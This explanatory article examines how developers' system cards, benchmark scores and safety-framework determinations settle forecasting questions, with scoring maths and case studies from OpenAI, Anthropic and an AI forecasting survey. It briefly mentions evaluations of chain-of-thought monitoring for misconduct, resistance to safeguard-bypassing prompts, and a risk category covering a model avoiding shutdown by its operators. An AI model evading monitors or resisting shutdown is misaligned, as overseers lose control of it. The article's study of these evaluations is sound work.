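# Developer-published capability evaluations as resolution sources for forecasts

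## Forecasting questions and the evaluation reports that settle them

A forecasting question is about a future event and is worded precisely enough that someone can check the answer later. Forecasters give a probability, and once the date arrives, someone looks up what happened. For an election, they read an official count. For artificial intelligence, they often read what the company that built a model (its developer) has published about it, such as a test score in the launch announcement or a statement in a safety report that the model has reached a dangerous level of some ability. In those cases, the developer is the subject of the forecast and also publishes the information that decides it.

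Metaculus, an online platform that collects and scores probabilities from thousands of forecasters, hosts several questions that are settled by developers' evaluation reports. Question 30753 is an example.

### The parts of a question

Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st…* (2024) opened in December 2024. The question came from AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, a set of predictions about AI progress that people could also make on Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold. Forecasters estimated the probability that OpenAI would report a system with "a pre-mitigation score of High or higher on CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks) before the end of 2025.

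The answer is YES if OpenAI reports a "pre-mitigation" grade of High for a model on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk, even if nobody builds a weapon and the model is never released. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework graded models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas of risk, and the pre-mitigation grade was the one a model received before OpenAI added safeguards. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that a model earned a High on CBRN if it could either enable an expert to develop a novel threat or help someone with roughly an introductory biology course behind them to create a known kind. OpenAI's grade stood at Medium when the survey ran, so the forecast concerned a rise of one level.

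The question's deadline was December 31, 2025. Metaculus also gives every question a closing date, after which forecasters can no longer change their answers, and a resolution date, when it expects to know the outcome. For this question, those dates were December 31 and January 1.

The resolution source is the document, body or person whose statement decides the answer, in this case OpenAI. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* advise writers to choose an authoritative public source, make sure it will still be available at resolution, and name a fallback in case publication stops. A separate checklist for approving questions warns against any question that depends on a person or group using particular words, since people under pressure tend to pick vaguer ones. Metaculus makes an exception for formal or well-defined terms, and "High" was one. Under the same checklist, Metaculus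 takes a question to be about what is true rather than what the source says, unless the author stresses otherwise, as the phrase "reported by OpenAI" does.

All of this belongs in the resolution criteria, the written rules that say which facts lead to which answer. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract, because two careful readers who interpret them differently are in effect forecasting different events, and one will get a bad score through no fault in judgement. Its guidelines also include a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which is whether a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively if the event in the question happened. A question about whether OpenAI will publish a "High" rating for CBRN passes this test, provided that OpenAI continues to grade CBRN.

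On Metaculus, only the platform's administrators can apply the criteria to the source, and the competition rules leave the final resolution to the platform's sole discretion. AI Digest's team resolved the survey's copy of the question as YES, after earlier announcing that it would give no answer. Two resolvers were therefore responsible for the same wording, and no rule required them to agree.

When a resolver cannot answer a question, Metaculus marks it Ambiguous if the facts are too uncertain to call, or Annulled if the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question has failed. In either case, nobody's forecast counts. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts the historical annulment rate on Metaculus, counting both outcomes, at about 8%. The paper also describes a system that writes questions automatically.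 An expert checked 100 of its questions by hand and annulled three because the data were unavailable. In one case a US government shutdown had halted data collection, and in the other two the permitted sources did not publish the required figure.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is a common way to grade a probability forecast after the question resolves. It equals (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the outcome is YES and 0 if it is NO. Lower scores are better.

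The survey's median respondent gave question 30753 a 30% chance of YES, according to Epoch AI, while the nine forecasters on Metaculus were at one point at 40%. If the question resolves YES, the 30% forecast scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 and the 40% forecast scores 0.36. If it resolves NO, they score 0.09 and 0.16. A 50% forecast always scores 0.25. When Bosse and colleagues ran language models on their 1,499 generated questions, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.134 and GPT-5 averaged 0.149. A score of 0.49 is bad by comparison, but one question is very little evidence about a forecaster, since an event with a true chance of 30% happens three times in ten.

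The Brier score squares the error so that your expected penalty is smallest when you state exactly what you believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a simpler rule, under which the score is the probability the forecaster gave to the correct outcome (higher is better), and explains that it is not "proper". Suppose you believe an event has a 70% chance. Under the simpler rule, stating 70% gives you an average score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while claiming certainty gives you 0.70, so you can raise your expected score by exaggerating.

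Because annulled questions aren't scored, the best answer is the chance of YES given that the question isn't annulled. A forecaster who gives YES a 30% chance, NO 50% and annulment 20% should enter 0.3 / 0.8, or 37.5%. Anyone who later takes that number as the overall chance of a dangerous model will overestimate the risk.

### What a developer publishes

Developers put out three kinds of statement that question writers use, often on the same day.

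The most visible evaluation report is the table of benchmark scores in a launch post. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 real software problems from the code-hosting site GitHub, and Epoch AI notes that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, often puts it first in its announcements. The table compares the new model's scores with those of older models and rivals, but it is much less dependable as a guide to how the developer got them. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 with a score of about 24% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the survey's organisers could list the figure only as unconfirmed, because their rules took account of cost and they had to estimate what the runs had cost. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) describe the 24% as their "best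 guess".

Four terms describe most of what such a table leaves unspecified. The harness, or scaffold, is the software around a model during a test, which supplies the prompts, tools, memory and retry rules. Pass@1 is the share of tasks a model solves on a single attempt. Pass@k is the share it solves at least once in *k* attempts. Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model to show its full ability. Changing the harness, the metric or the elicitation can change the same model's score.

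The second kind of statement appears in the system card (or model card), the report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 5, 2026) is a typical example. OpenAI begins by naming the model and the older model to compare it with, and refers readers to its blog for a description of the model. It lists the kinds of data used in training (public web pages and material from partners, users and human trainers) but gives no quantities.

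OpenAI then tests the model's behaviour, measuring how often it produces forbidden content, how well it resists prompts meant to bypass its safeguards, whether it accidentally destroys a user's work, and how well it handles medical conversations. For older models, the company uses the latest versions and warns that the values "may vary slightly" from those it published at launch. A single model name can therefore have two official scores, so question writers need to specify which one counts when a narrow margin could decide the outcome.

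The card also covers whether a monitor can spot misconduct by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI revised this section on April 24, seven weeks after publication. It labelled the change, but a resolver who opened the card in May read a different text from one who opened it in March. In the same section, OpenAI says it will drop two of the tests from future cards until it has repaired them.

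OpenAI begins the card's account of dangerous capabilities by stating that it tried "a variety of elicitation methods", including prompting and scaffolding, but that the results are a lower bound because better prompting, further training or longer runs could reveal more capability. A low score in this part of a card is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot do something, while a high score is much better evidence that it can.

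The third kind of statement is the determination, a developer's formal statement that a model has or has not reached a capability threshold. Several developers have written safety frameworks that define these thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and the company also puts its determinations in the card. In its three determinations for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI treated the model as High in biology and chemistry, treated it as High in cybersecurity, and saw no plausible chance that it reached High in AI self-improvement. Each determination gives a level without a probability or margin.

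OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the company as "treating" its main reasoning model as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, while conceding that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* card uses the same wording. From this wording, readers can be certain which safeguards the company decided to apply, but they learn less about what the model can do.

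### Four kinds of reliability

Asking whether a developer's report is a "reliable" resolution source runs several questions together. There are at least four, and a report can do well on one and badly on another:

1. Does it appear in time? A developer can run a test impeccably and keep the result to itself, which settles nothing. The writers of Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026*, a question about a test whose results come from OpenAI, allowed for this: if no 2026 results come out, the question resolves as ambiguous.
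2. Does it state accurately what the developer measured? A punctual report can still contain a slip. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI prints scores of 63.3% and 62.6% on a medical benchmark and gives the drop as 0.8 points. That is presumably rounding, and harmless unless somebody has written a question that turns on a tenth of a point.
3. Is what the developer measured what the question meant? OpenAI announced 71.7% for o3 on SWE-bench Verified well before the survey's deadline. Binksmith and colleagues refused the figure all the same, because they took it to be a best-of-five score and their question admitted only single attempts.
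4. Do its categories last until the deadline? OpenAI went on publishing system cards throughout 2025, but in April it removed persuasion from its framework. A sister question, on whether persuasion would reach High, ended without an answer.

The fourth is the easiest to overlook, because nothing is wrong with the source on the day someone writes the question, and it gets worse with time. Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved the…* (2025), which opened in July 2025, uses the category's new name, "Biological and Chemical", and stays open until 2041. OpenAI's terminology is unlikely to stay the same for that long. A similar question about Anthropic, Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed…* (2025), runs to 2036 and depends in the same way on Anthropic's numbered CBRN levels.

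Question writers use developer reports mostly for practical reasons. The reports are public and dated, so checking one is quick. Speed matters because Metaculus rejects questions that would take its administrators more than about fifteen minutes to resolve, unless they are important enough, and Bosse and colleagues found that careful resolution by hand took thirteen minutes on average even with AI assistance.

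The reports also come out early. OpenAI published scores for o3 months before it released the model, when most outsiders could not run it. For dangerous capabilities, the developer's figures may be the only ones. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues could not find a public result for o3 on Cybench, the set of hacking tasks that their survey had asked about. They inferred that o3 would beat the earlier o1 on Cybench because o3 had scored 58% on OpenAI's own hacking test, up from 23% for o1.

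## What a model can do and what its developer reports

Binksmith and colleagues inferred that o3 would beat o1 on Cybench, which was a judgment about the model's hacking ability. Their survey question was about published scores, so o3's ability could not affect the answer until someone published its score. A forecaster could therefore have been right about o3 and still have lost points.

### From a capability to a YES

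When a developer's report settles a question, the forecaster has to think about a chain of events. A model must have the capability, and someone must test for it well enough to notice. The result must come out before the deadline, and the resolver must accept it. There is also a way to get a YES without the capability, for instance if the test is faulty or the developer declares a threshold reached to be on the safe side. Adding the two routes gives

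P(YES) = P(C) × *t* × *r* × *a* + (1 − P(C)) × *f*

where

- P(C) is the probability that a model covered by the question has the capability by the deadline;
- *t* is the probability that someone tests for the capability and finds it, if it exists;
- *r* is the probability that the result comes out in time, if a test has found the capability;
- *a* is the probability that the resolver accepts the result as a YES, if it has come out;
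- *f* is the probability of a YES if no such model has the capability.

C needs a definition that doesn't mention the report, such as "could solve 80% of these tasks with good elicitation". Each of *t*, *r* and *a* is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, so the product is exact however the steps depend on each other. But a forecaster who uses a developer's general publishing rate for *r* is assuming that developers publish alarming results as readily as dull ones. The formula also applies only if a missing report resolves the question as NO. If the criteria annul the question instead, the forecaster should divide the result by the probability that the question isn't annulled, as in the 37.5% example above.

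Each of these steps has failed or nearly failed. Testing is the least visible step. One of the survey's benchmarks was RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine learning problems from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The survey's final RE-Bench figure came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have scored higher if someone had tested them.

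A test can also lack a standard of comparison. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated when language models would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The median respondent expected this after 2030. The researchers then measured the human baseline and found that a model had already passed it. That model was o3, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

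A better model occasionally gets a lower score. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, correctly answered 91.4% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, compared with 95.4% for o3 with browsing. OpenAI's staff checked the answers by hand and found cases in which the new model's more thorough research had exposed possible errors in the answer key.

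A resolver can miss a published result. While the survey was running, its organisers told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%. Binksmith and colleagues later learned that the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured o1 at 45%.

Finally, acceptance can depend on one person. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts about AI, oversaw the survey's resolutions and chose its scoring method. He also made forecasts, and for that reason stayed anonymous on the leaderboard, as he explains in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. AI Digest answered the CBRN question YES, but in July 2026 the Metaculus copy was still unresolved and showed a 10% chance.

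### A worked example

The following inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose a forecaster thinks a capability is 80% likely to exist by the deadline, so P(C) = 0.8. Let *t* = 0.9, *r* = 0.8, *a* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.05. Then

P(YES) = 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.547 + 0.010 ≈ 0.56.

A capability that exists passes all three middle steps only 68% of the time, even though each step looks like a minor obstacle.

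A forecaster who enters 0.8 has estimated only what the model can do. Their expected Brier score is 0.557 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.443 × (0.8 − 0)² ≈ 0.306, while entering 0.557 would give about 0.247. The difference, about 0.059, is the square of the gap between the two probabilities. Ignoring the chain adds this much to the forecaster's score on average, even if they understand the technology perfectly.

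The same numbers give the probability that the model has the capability once the question has resolved. A YES has probability 0.557, of which 0.547 comes from cases where the capability exists, so after a YES the capability is about 98% likely. A NO has probability 0.443, of which 0.8 × (1 − 0.684) = 0.253 comes from cases where the capability exists but something went wrong later, so after a NO the capability is still about 57% likely.

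This asymmetry arises because a real capability can be missed at three separate points, while the question rarely resolves YES without the capability. The forecaster starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the capability. A YES multiplies those odds by 0.684 / 0.05, or nearly 14, and a NO multiplies them by 0.316 / 0.95, or about a third. After a NO, the odds still favour the capability by about 4 to 3, so it would be a mistake to treat that result as proof that the model fell short.

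### When a YES comes without the capability

All of this depends on *f* being small. Contamination, where a model gets access to a test's answers, is one thing that raises it. OpenAI warns that a model with a browser may find solutions online and earn a high score without the ability the test is meant to measure.

Precautionary determinations raise *f* much more. On July 17, 2025, OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, while admitting, as it later did for GPT-5, that evidence was missing. A developer that follows this policy will declare the threshold reached whenever it can't rule the capability out, including in many cases where the model lacks it. If the resolver counts such a declaration, the question resolves YES.

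If *f* rises to 0.5 in the worked example and everything else stays the same, the capability is about 85% likely after a YES and 72% likely after a NO, so neither answer moves the forecaster far from the original 80%. If *f* reaches 0.684, the forecaster stays at 80% after either answer. Above that, a YES would be evidence against the capability, though it is hard to see why a developer would be more likely to declare a threshold reached when the model falls short of it.

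A more realistic reversal is in the direction of the forecaster's error. People who enter P(C) forecast too high when the chain is long and *f* is small, and too low when P(C) is low and *f* is large. The table below, again with illustrative inputs, shows three cases in which the right forecast is nearly identical.

| Case | P(C) | *t* × *r* × *a* | *f* | P(YES) | Capability after YES | Capability after NO |
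|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.80 | 0.684 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 98% | 57% |
| Thorough testing, prompt publication | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 97% | 14% |
| Precautionary determination | 0.30 | 0.684 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 37% | 21% |

Three people could each enter 56% for a different one of these reasons, and they would receive the same score whatever happened. No one could tell from their forecasts alone which of them thought the capability likely.

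On July 1, 2025, Metaculus opened a question on when OpenAI would first report High capability in biology and chemistry. Its only forecaster predicted April 14, 2026, but OpenAI announced its precautionary High designation for ChatGPT agent sixteen days after the question opened. The earlier date could mean that the forecaster underestimated the models or that they underestimated OpenAI's caution.

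### The AI 2025 Forecasting Survey

The AI 2025 Forecasting Survey is the main evidence on how people answer questions like these. AI Digest ran it with researchers from the AI Futures Project from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, while people in the field were debating whether AI progress was stalling. Binksmith and colleagues counted 421 respondents after filtering the data. All eleven questions were optional. Five were about benchmarks, four about OpenAI's risk levels, one about the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and one about how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem.

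AI Digest found its respondents mainly through its posts on X and its newsletter, so they were far from a random sample. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior. 73% claimed professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

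For the questions with numerical answers, Epoch AI gives these medians and outcomes:

| Question | Level during the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
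| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1. Where the table gives two levels, the later one is from after the announcement of o3 partway through the survey.

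The median forecasts were good on RE-Bench and FrontierMath and reasonable on SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld. They were 20 points too low on Cybench, put revenue at about half its eventual level, and overestimated public concern. Three of the four questions on OpenAI's risk levels resolved YES, with median forecasts of 60%, 65% and 30%, and the fourth ended without an answer. The average Brier score on those three was 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time, though three questions are too few to say much about skill.

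Respondents could also give a range that they thought 80% likely to contain the answer. Epoch AI found that 87% of these ranges contained the outcome for SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, so they were slightly too wide. The share was 70% for Cybench and only 58% for revenue, where the ranges were much too narrow.

The accuracy of the median forecast on FrontierMath was partly luck. According to Epoch AI, the median among people who answered before the o3 announcement was around 30% below the final value, and the median among those who answered afterwards was around 10% above it. The pooled median was 40%, almost exactly right. The later group also had the advantage of having read a developer's report.

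### What a good record shows

Respondents who did well on the benchmark questions accurately predicted which scores would be on record at the end of 2025. This required some idea of how good the models would be, so their accuracy is some evidence that they understood AI capabilities. But errors about how scores would be measured and reported can cancel out an error about the models. If Claude Opus 4.5 could have scored 1.4 on RE-Bench, the median forecast of 1.1 would have been a poor estimate of what AI could do but still an excellent forecast of the score used to resolve the question.

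The survey also gives a reason for caution, because performance on its questions didn't distinguish between two views of AI's future. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but the two groups performed about equally well, with average scores of −0.014 and +0.059 on the survey's scale (higher is better), a difference well within chance.

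Individual records are just as hard to interpret. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third, reviewed her answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence and found she had been too optimistic about progress on almost every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where o3's score came out about a week after she registered her forecast.

### Whether reports follow capability closely enough

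One reasonable reply is that developers test their strongest models constantly and like to publish good scores, so over a year or more the reported scores ought to rise about as fast as the models improve. A forecaster interested in the trend could then ignore the steps between a model's ability and its reported score. AI Futures Project relies on similar reasoning when it says that, because forecasters were about right on benchmarks, AI is "naively" on track to surpass humans at every cognitive task in 2030, the forecasters' median date.

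There is good evidence that the scores developers publish on ordinary benchmarks are usually accurate. Epoch AI compared developers' published scores on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, with its own runs of frontier models released between 2023 and 2025. The scores agreed closely for most developers, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation was rare. This was despite almost everyone setting up the test differently, as Epoch found separately.

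Developers sometimes report higher scores than independent evaluators find. Anthropic reported that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs and attributed the gap to differences in settings. On FrontierMath, OpenAI reported roughly 25% for o3, while the best result in Epoch's own figures was about 19%.

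Errors of this size matter less to a trend than to a single question. If a developer's scores are always five points too high, the yearly rise is still correct. Epoch AI corrected the final OSWorld score from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. The correction was small compared with the rise of more than 40 points, but it would have reversed the answer to a question about whether any model would reach 70%.

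Trends are less reliable when the source or the test changes partway through. The FrontierMath series starts with OpenAI's figure for o3 and ends with one of Epoch's, which gives a rise of about 17 points. With Epoch's figures at both ends, the rise is 22 points. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks use live data from the web. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence behind AI forecasts, found that such problems were widespread. New benchmark versions did not always keep the same scale, testing protocols changed, and many observations depended on a handful of sources. A long series of scores can therefore contain much less independent evidence than it appears to. Even Epoch AI's index of overall capability, which combines many benchmarks, uses some developer-reported scores alongside Epoch's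 own runs and outside leaderboards.

Old reports can also distort a yearly trend. The survey's starting revenue figure of $4.7 billion used an August 2024 number for OpenAI. Epoch AI puts the companies' combined revenue level at about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Growth over 2025 was therefore about 4.8-fold, but measuring from the survey's figure gives nearly 6.5-fold.

Reported scores on heavily used benchmarks are a fair guide to how fast performance on them is rising over a year or more. The agreement on GPQA doesn't show that the same holds for dangerous capabilities, because it concerns scores that developers chose to publish, on a test that outsiders could repeat. It doesn't cover models that nobody tested, or thresholds that a developer, out of caution, declares a model has reached.

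Biology offers a rare direct measurement to compare with a developer's declaration about its model. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to try laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models from the summer of 2025, some of which had their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 5.2% of the group with language models completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The median predictions of 77 forecasters had been 27% for the group with models and 12% for the group without.

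These forecasters expected too much of the models, but the survey's respondents gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would report High on CBRN in 2025, and that question resolved YES. The comparison is loose because the two groups were different people and a laboratory success rate is not the same as OpenAI's threshold. Still, we would expect this pattern if OpenAI were reporting more capability than models had shown in helping novices.

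Epoch AI instead interprets the survey result as showing that respondents underestimated how much models could help non-experts, and says that GPT-5.2 "seems to have met this bar". That may be true of GPT-5.2, which came out after the trial's models. But the YES alone is weak evidence for it, because OpenAI had already applied the High label to ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 without being sure it was warranted.

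## Thresholds that a developer declares reached

People at the company decide whether a model has reached a threshold, and no test score triggers that decision automatically. This is why OpenAI could label ChatGPT agent High without being sure that it had reached that level. OpenAI and Anthropic make this decision in roughly the same way. They write a threshold, run tests that approximate it, ask specialists and staff what the results mean, and have senior executives sign off.

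### How developers make a determination

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model is High in biology and chemistry if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice, and compares the model's help with that of the tools available in 2021. The corresponding threshold in Anthropic's policy at the time, CBRN-3, covered models that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain biological or chemical weapons and use them. Neither definition puts a number on "meaningful" or "significantly", so two specialists could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model has reached the threshold.

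Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a number, but it is hard to measure. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways of meeting the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace at which models improve, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have before. Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect without much help from AI, and also with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further. Anthropic also warns that doubling the pace of progress isn't the same as doubling its researchers' productivity, presumably because a researcher who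 writes code twice as fast still has to wait for the same experiments to run.

The tests are usually proxies, since evaluators won't ask novices to build a real weapon. For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the model's system card, people with only the internet scored 25% on average, while people who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, about two and a half times as much. That is a large effect, but a good plan doesn't show that its writer could produce a working weapon. In Active Site's laboratory trial, novices with language models did no better than novices without them. Evaluators could therefore reach opposite determinations depending on whether they trust the written test or the laboratory trial.

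Someone therefore has to judge what the evidence means, and much of it may be private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what Anthropic shared to support its February 2026 risk report, including an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for signs of faster research, and the questions from a survey of how staff used the models.

By August it had become hard to judge whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Anthropic said that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted report, according to Zinner, and thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by July 15. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that it hadn't. With a factor this close to 2, the answer depends on which baseline the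 company uses and how much of the speed-up it credits to AI.

In the last step at OpenAI, a group of staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Neither process gave an outside evaluator a vote. Forecasting a determination therefore means predicting a decision by a small group of people, usually on the date of a product launch.

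### Reached, not ruled out, and safeguards on

People often report determinations as if they were all the same, but developers make three different statements:

- The model has reached the threshold. This is a claim about the model.
- We cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold. This is a claim about the evidence.
- We have switched on the safeguards. This is a claim about what the company has done.

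A developer can activate the safeguards tied to a capability threshold without declaring that a model has reached it. On May 22, 2025, Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for Claude Opus 4. These are tighter measures against theft of the model and against its misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The company said that it hadn't yet determined whether Opus 4 had definitively passed the threshold that requires these protections, but that it could no longer clearly rule out the risk, as it had for every earlier model.

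OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent eight weeks later. Precautionary policies explain this pattern. Anthropic's required the stronger safeguards unless the company could show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. As models improve, they do well on the proxy tests before anyone has strong evidence of what they can do in practice, so for a while the company can't show whether a model is safe or dangerous. It applies the safeguards at the start of this period, but may not claim that the model has reached the threshold until much later, if ever.

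On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, it designated Astra its first model at that level. The framework's April 2025 version describes a Critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

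| Case | Developer says the threshold is reached | Developer cannot rule it out | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Undetermined | Yes | ASL-3 protections on |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | No, but treats it as reached | Yes | High safeguards on |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | No | Yes | Stricter internal controls |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Yes | No longer at issue | Limited access to its full cyber abilities |

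For Astra, the choice of wording changed the resolution date by 25 days, which matters only if a deadline falls between the two dates. For Claude Opus 4, it could change the answer itself. Anthropic's announcement in May resolved "Will Anthropic activate ASL-3 protections in 2025?" as YES but left "Will Anthropic say that a model has reached the CBRN-3 threshold?" open.

### Early signs in system cards

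Developers often hint at a determination before they make it, and forecasters read system cards for these hints. The best-known example is in the February 2025 card for Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of its High threshold, because they could almost give novices real help in making biological threats that already exist. It expected models to cross that threshold "in the near future".

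In April OpenAI reported that its next models, o3 and o4-mini, did not reach High in any category. But Binksmith and colleagues picked out another passage from the same announcement, in which OpenAI said that the two models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. The company considered the immediate risk limited, because such experts already know a great deal, but said that the ability might be a leading indicator. In a June blog post on biology, it said it expected upcoming models to reach High, and ChatGPT agent followed in July.

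The "near future" in the February card turned out to be a little under five months. A forecaster who relied on the card would have lost by betting on the very next model, but would have won by betting on the end of the year if the resolver counted precautionary determinations. The June post was a strong hint, and it was public before Metaculus opened its question on July 1 about the date of OpenAI's first High report, so the lone forecaster who chose April 2026 could have used it.

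These remarks can be more useful than a test score, because they come from the company that will decide whether the threshold has been reached. A forecaster can learn about the model from a score of 60% on some biology test, but a company that describes its model as "on the cusp" also reveals how it interprets the score and that it is already preparing to declare the threshold reached.

In autumn 2026, Anthropic's system cards gave the same hint in numbers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7-fold in a later card for a Haiku model. Including recent internal models raised the figure to about 1.9. Anthropic's threshold was a twofold speed-up, so readers could see the estimates approaching it, though part of the rise came from adding models that outsiders hadn't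 been able to see.

These cases stand out because a determination followed the hint. To judge how much weight "on the cusp" deserves, a forecaster would also need to count the warnings that were not followed by a determination.

### The survey's four questions on risk levels

Most of these problems affected at least one of the survey's four questions about OpenAI's risk levels. For each of four areas, AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would report, by the end of 2025, a system with a higher pre-mitigation grade than o1-preview, a reasoning model from September 2024.

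In the o1-preview system card, OpenAI graded the model Medium on CBRN and Low on cybersecurity. Of the two main accounts of the survey, the one by Epoch AI reports these grades correctly, while the one by Binksmith and colleagues swaps them. The survey questions also fit only Epoch AI's version. Each was meant to require a rise of one level, and the CBRN question required High while the cybersecurity question required Medium. A forecaster who relied on the wrong account would have thought that CBRN needed to rise two levels and that cybersecurity had already reached the required level.

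| Risk area | o1-preview | Needed for YES | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Medium | 60% | YES |
| Model autonomy | Low | Medium | 65% | YES |
| CBRN | Medium | High | 30% | YES |
| Persuasion | Medium | High | 40% | Annulled |

The questions on autonomy and cybersecurity resolved quickly. OpenAI rated o3-mini, a small reasoning model, Medium on model autonomy when it released the model on January 31, eleven days after the survey closed. That category covered a model's ability to act on its own, including improving itself and avoiding shutdown by its operators. Deep Research reached Medium on cybersecurity in February.

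In April, OpenAI rewrote its framework to track three categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Nuclear and radiological risks were no longer among them. OpenAI also dropped the Low and Medium levels and kept only High and Critical. The questions on autonomy and cybersecurity both depended on a "Medium" grade, but they could still be resolved because OpenAI had already given the grades. If it had released o3-mini and Deep Research three months later, all four questions might have been hard to resolve.

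In May, Binksmith and colleagues announced that the CBRN and persuasion questions would both resolve as ambiguous. They had little choice on persuasion. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into influence operations. None of these produces a grade, so a model could have become extremely persuasive by December without OpenAI publishing anything that could resolve the question.

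The CBRN question resolved YES instead. This required AI Digest to accept that the new biological and chemical category could stand in for the old CBRN one, and that "treating" a model as High counts as reporting it as High.

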